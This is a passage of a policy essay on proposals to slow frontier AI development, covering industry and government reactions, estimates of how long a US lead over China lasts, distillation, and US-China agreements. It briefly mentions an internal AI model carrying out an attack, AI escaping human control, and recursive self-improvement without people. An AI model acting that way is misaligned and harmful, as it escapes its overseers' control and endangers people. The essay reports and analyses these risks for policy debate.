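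In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei outlined legislation that included a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without people. He still rejected a pause as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he didn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. He also conceded that being ahead "accelerates the field". Mowshowitz pressed this point in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, arguing that Anthropic encourages other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as to improve their safety. If he's right, a company that builds a lead so that it can slow down later will gain less time when it does.

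### Who supported a slowdown?

Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said OpenAI would let in independent evaluators too. Alberto reported in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also supported the proposal. But The New Indian Express pointed out that the endorsements were easy to make, because none specified a rate of progress.

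ETV Bharat reported in September that Mark Zuckerberg had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and had cited Meta's decision to delay its Muse model over safety and security concerns. According to The New Indian Express, the heads of Meta, Nvidia and Musk's company had telephoned Donald Trump a month earlier and stopped a proposed self-regulator for the industry, arguing that it would entrench the top three labs.

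Trump rejected the slowdown. He said the United States was ahead of China and had to stay there because "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, *AI slow down*, 2026). Mint's *‘Trump, Xi Too Consumed To Save The World From AI’* reports that he called the safety warnings a "sick conspiracy". He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them.

The economist George Stigler argued that industries generally acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit, often at the expense of newer competitors. A law that required an expensive certificate for each new level of capability could preserve the companies' ranking at the time Congress passed it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but doesn't think the industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic is winning that competition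 and preparing to sell shares to the public.

This is a good reason to keep Anthropic from writing the rules, but not to go without rules. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank supervisor works for the regulator. As The New Indian Express notes, an AI company would invite and contract its own evaluators, and would keep a narrow power to redact their findings. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has objected that METR, an evaluation group Amodei names as a candidate, shares investors and staff with Anthropic. Congress could address both problems by having a public body choose and pay the evaluators.

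Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. Amodei also welcomed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that Trump and six technology companies signed in late September, because it recommended similar steps. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general.) The accord suggests that Trump would accept some outside checks on AI companies even though he opposed a slowdown.

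### How much time does a lead buy?

If Chinese labs continue at their usual pace, American labs can delay their own progress by the length of their lead before China catches up, however they spread out the delay. Suppose the lead is six months. If American labs stop improving their models, the lead lasts six months. If they work at half speed instead, it shrinks by half a month each month and lasts a year, but they make only six months' worth of progress in that year, so the total delay is still six months.

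Recent estimates put the American lead at under a year, which is too short for the extra year or two Amodei wants. A delay that long requires a lead of 12 to 24 months, which is what Anthropic wanted the United States to have by 2028. Amodei's plan therefore needs either a much larger lead than the present one or a slowdown in China too.

If American labs stopped, Chinese labs might slow down even without an agreement, if much of their progress depends on American work. Let *s* be the share of their progress that would continue without new American models and methods to learn from. Chinese labs would then move at *s* times their usual pace, so an American lead of *L* months would last *L*/*s* months. If *s* is one-half, a six-month lead would last a year.

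| Estimate of the lead | Delay if Chinese progress is independent | Delay if half of it depends on new US work |
|---|---|---|
| Asia Society: 2–3 months | 2–3 months | 4–6 months |
| Sullivan: 6 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| Epoch AI's average plus two months: 9 months | 9 months | 18 months |
| Anthropic's target for 2028: 12–24 months | 12–24 months | 24–48 months |

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to Epoch AI's average because American labs keep their best models to themselves for a time before release, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly.

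#### How much do Chinese labs depend on American ones?

ChinaTalk calls this dependence "drafting", after cyclists who save energy by riding behind a leader. Distillation is one form. Chinese labs can also wait for American companies to prove that a method works, or buy the same training data several months later at a much lower price. They may learn from published research or stolen secrets.

ChinaTalk's estimate starts from work by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. IFP calculated that the leading American labs have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese labs, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. It estimated that distillation cancels about half of that lead, or 6.5 months, using evidence that included DeepSeek's own distillation experiments. The remaining 6.5 months is close to the gap Epoch AI measured. ChinaTalk thinks the full benefit of drafting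 is a little larger, since IFP counted only distillation.

The result depends heavily on the compute figure. Each improvement in AI requires multiplying compute, so the lead should grow roughly with the logarithm of the ratio. If 16 times the compute gives a 13-month lead, ten times gives about 11 months and five times only seven or eight. A fivefold advantage would therefore explain nearly the whole gap, leaving little to drafting. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) implies that same fivefold ratio, giving the United States 75% of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15%. IFP's figure is more relevant because it compares labs rather than countries, but it is also uncertain because labs don't publish full accounts of their compute.

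The table's last column is also too optimistic about a sudden stop, because Chinese labs could keep learning from existing American models until they had almost caught up. On ChinaTalk's figures, that would take six or seven months, after which they would have nobody to follow. Without American help they would be 13 or 14 months behind, so they might not be able to go further until more than a year into the pause. But if the models they had built by learning from American ones sped up their own research, they could pull ahead much sooner. A year-long American stop might therefore end with the two countries level or with China somewhat ahead, and nobody knows which is more likely.

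Recursive self-improvement would make the calculation even harder, because the estimates of the lead come from a period of slower progress. If AI doubled the speed of Chinese research, a Chinese lab could close a six-month gap in three months while American labs paused. Chinese labs would probably speed up less than American labs because they have fewer chips to run AI researchers on, but American labs would not be using that advantage during a pause.

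#### Blocking copies and delaying releases

Amodei wants to stop distillation as well as slow down, but on IFP's figures, doing both would gain no more time than slowing down alone. If half of Chinese progress depends on new American work, Chinese labs would take 13 months to close a 6.5-month lead once American labs paused. If American labs first stopped all distillation and their lead grew to 13 months, closing it would also take 13 months, because Chinese labs would have no distillation left to lose. The larger lead would be safer to rely on, since it wouldn't require Chinese progress to slow down just when American labs paused.

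American labs are trying to block distillation, and now hide their models' full reasoning and look for accounts that seem to be collecting data. ChinaTalk reports early evidence from Anthropic that this has cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%, though Anthropic expects distillers to find ways around it. The defences are weaker for programming, because customers have to see the code a model writes and many of the actions it takes. Alibaba's largest reported campaign, with 151 million exchanges, targeted long tasks and software engineering, which matters because programming skill helps AI to improve itself.

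Labs could also keep building new models but test them privately for longer before release. If they waited six more months, Chinese labs would have no new US models to study during that time, so the US lead might hardly change. ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could regulate this way without an agreement with China.

But delaying a model's release doesn't slow the development of capabilities, and an unreleased model can still be dangerous. An internal OpenAI model carried out the attack that helped change Amodei's mind. A long delay also leaves a few people at one company with sole use of the most capable AI, which Davidson and colleagues consider one route to a coup. Outside evaluators would be even more important during the delay.

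Restricting compute or automated AI research would address the internal danger more directly. ChinaTalk expects that the United States would lose part of its lead this way, but probably not all of it. Chinese labs are short of chips, and cutting American labs' compute would slow their progress less than proportionally. The estimate isn't precise enough to set a safe speed to the nearest month, but it undermines the common assumption that China catches up by a full month for every month of American restraint.

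### "A gift to China"

*Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) takes Trump's side. The objection is strongest against an agreement that the United States keeps and China breaks. The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* compares an AI pacing deal to the Paris climate agreement, under which the United States promised deep emissions cuts while China could let its emissions rise until about 2030. The newsletter argues that nobody could inspect Chinese AI, so a deal would slow only the United States.

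In Paris the two countries had openly made different promises. A pacing deal could apply the same limit to both, but inspection would still be difficult. Amodei's model for a speed limit is SALT, the Cold War talks in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missiles. Satellites could count missile launchers, but as The New Indian Express points out, nobody can tell from outside whether a data centre is training a successor model.

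A better precedent for an AI agreement is the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which other countries could detect, but not underground tests, which were much harder to detect. An AI agreement could also start with what outsiders can check. American researchers can already test China's open-weight models without Beijing's permission. Checking models that a lab has trained but not released would require people inside the lab, which is where Amodei's first step could help with his third. But Beijing would be unlikely to let foreign evaluators into its labs unless Washington did the same, and an American official who fears Chinese spies might well refuse.

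Amodei asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The New Indian Express sees a tension here, though the two are arithmetically compatible. Its more serious criticism draws on a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one scenario the preprint models, called Subversion, the leading country pauses while the lagging country races to overtake it. This ends when the lagging country comes to expect more harm to itself from a catastrophe. Cutting its chip supply doesn't have the same effect. The newspaper complains that Amodei gave three paragraphs to chips and a single sentence to sharing incident information with Beijing.

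That may be right in a simple model, but chip controls affect how fast China could overtake the United States, while evidence of danger affects whether it wants to. A government that doubts it can persuade Beijing has reason to want both. However, controls may lead Chinese officials to see warnings as another attempt to hold them back.

Language may have a similar effect at home. In a letter to *The Straits Times*, *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, Falcucci objects that Amodei wants Beijing to negotiate while calling it a "grave danger". He cites a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made the public more resistant to cooperating against common threats. The study is some evidence for the critics' claim about framing, though Falcucci acknowledges that it tested the public, not political leaders. He suggests talking more about what both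 countries stand to lose.

### A coalition against a shared danger

A group of democracies can't protect itself from every AI danger by controlling its own companies. Ryan (2026), a former UN official, made this argument in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, written for the Toda Peace Institute in reply to Amodei's June essay. A pathogen designed with AI would spread regardless of countries' alliances, and an AI that escaped control outside the coalition could attack countries inside it.

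Ryan thinks a closed coalition lacks two things. It can't inspect AI development where it has no access, and it has little legitimacy with countries that had no say in its rules. Amodei compares AI to nuclear weapons, but Ryan notes that the nuclear age also produced the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the inspection system of the International Atomic Energy Agency, both designed for rivals as well as friends. Ryan wants four things:

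- a UN General Assembly process on verifying frontier AI, before the next major leap in capability
- a central role in setting testing standards for the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks
- inspection methods, based on experience with arms control, that can work when trust is low
- a body with broader legitimacy than any one coalition, which could certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them if necessary

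The first of these would have to move very fast. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature 23 years after the first atomic bombs, while Amodei feared a disastrous swarm within six to 12 months. Ryan recalls that talks on verifying the Biological Weapons Convention collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft after a decade of work. He takes this as a reason to start early, but it is also a reason to let smaller groups act while the UN negotiates.

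Amodei partly answered Ryan in September by making coordination with authoritarian governments his third step. By The Korea Times' figures, a deal between Washington and Beijing would cover about 90% of the world's AI computing capacity, so it could slow frontier AI development without a UN General Assembly vote. But it wouldn't make the rules fair to other countries. Many poorer countries have weak cyber defences and hospitals that an epidemic would soon overwhelm, and Ryan complains that the June essay mentions the developing world only as a recipient of benefits. The New Indian Express adds that every tool Amodei proposes for slowing China would also slow India.

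The Korea Times suggests that middle powers pool their resources, since few could build rival frontier models alone. It also proposes that the United States and China use a slowdown to set up three systems: checks for secret development, independent tests of dangerous capabilities, and shared incident monitoring with crisis plans. Voluntary promises would come first, then binding rules and an international body to enforce them. It reports that nine of 12 leading AI companies have set thresholds for extra caution, but they have no common benchmark. Agreeing on one would be a useful task for countries that don't own the models, because it mostly takes technical skill and a reputation for fairness.

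Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks what it is supposed to lead in. One country might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems while the other has AI in more factories and hospitals. He thinks a lead matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other, for example by letting it attack power grids in a way the other can't detect or repair.

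Amodei's rule that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead is hard to apply because the lead varies by capability. The United States might be six months ahead in general models and behind in manufacturing drones. How far it could slow down would depend on which gap officials count, and people who oppose a slowdown can always choose the smallest. To use the rule, a government would have to decide in advance which capabilities it was worried about and how to measure them.

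Bauschard also finds a contradiction in Amodei's fears. When Amodei discusses safety, he worries that AI may escape human control, but when he discusses China, he worries that it will obey the Chinese government and help it dominate democracies. These fears are compatible because he treats them as alternatives. Chinese projects might lose control of their AI, but if they kept control, they could use it for conquest.

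The two dangers call for different policies. The United States would want Chinese labs to have the best safety methods available if it were guarding against the first danger, but as little help as possible if it were guarding against the second.

### What have Washington and Beijing agreed?

Chinese commentators were suspicious of American calls for restraint from the start. In June, a research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai published *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), which noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock market listing days before its call. The centre said the company had asked labs to slow down or pause, but Clark and Favaro had asked for the option to do so.

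Beijing showed no interest in Amodei's slowdown either. *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, called his September proposal an attempt to hold back China's development and "exclude China from the global AI governance system", as quoted by Alberto. The newspaper isn't the government, but its complaint is understandable, because Amodei wanted China to accept limits while the United States kept its lead and tightened its chip controls. A Chinese official could reasonably see that as asking China to stay behind permanently.

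The two governments have nevertheless agreed on some narrower matters. In November 2024 they agreed that AI should not make decisions about nuclear weapons. The Korea Times reported in September 2026 that the US Treasury and Chinese economic planners were discussing financial stability and the misuse of AI by malign actors. The newspaper suggested adding loss of control and recursive self-improvement to the talks. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still wanted to keep China from catching up, and had said that if China took the lead in AI, "nothing else would matter".

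Xi Jinping visited Washington later that month. On 25 September the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with another exchange due by November, according to Axios. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Amodei applauded the reporting channel but still wanted Washington to maintain export controls.

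Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They reportedly reached an understanding on human control of military AI, but neither side put it in a written statement. Without a text, outsiders can't tell which weapons it covers, or whether "control" means approving every strike or only being able to switch a system off. The 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons was at least public, although outsiders can't inspect either country's command systems to check that both are keeping it.

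None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI or lets one inspect the other's labs. Still, they are hard to reconcile with Altman's claim that there is no third option. The United States and China can agree to warn each other about accidents while competing over chips and models, before either has won. This third option is modest, but it would become more substantial if the two governments agreed on something they could check, such as common tests for dangerous capabilities.

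The incident channel will probably provide the first evidence of whether the cooperation works. An attack like the one on Hugging Face could easily cross a border, and the country whose lab caused it would have to decide whether to tell its main rival. Other governments could then see how quickly the warning came and whether it was detailed enough to help.
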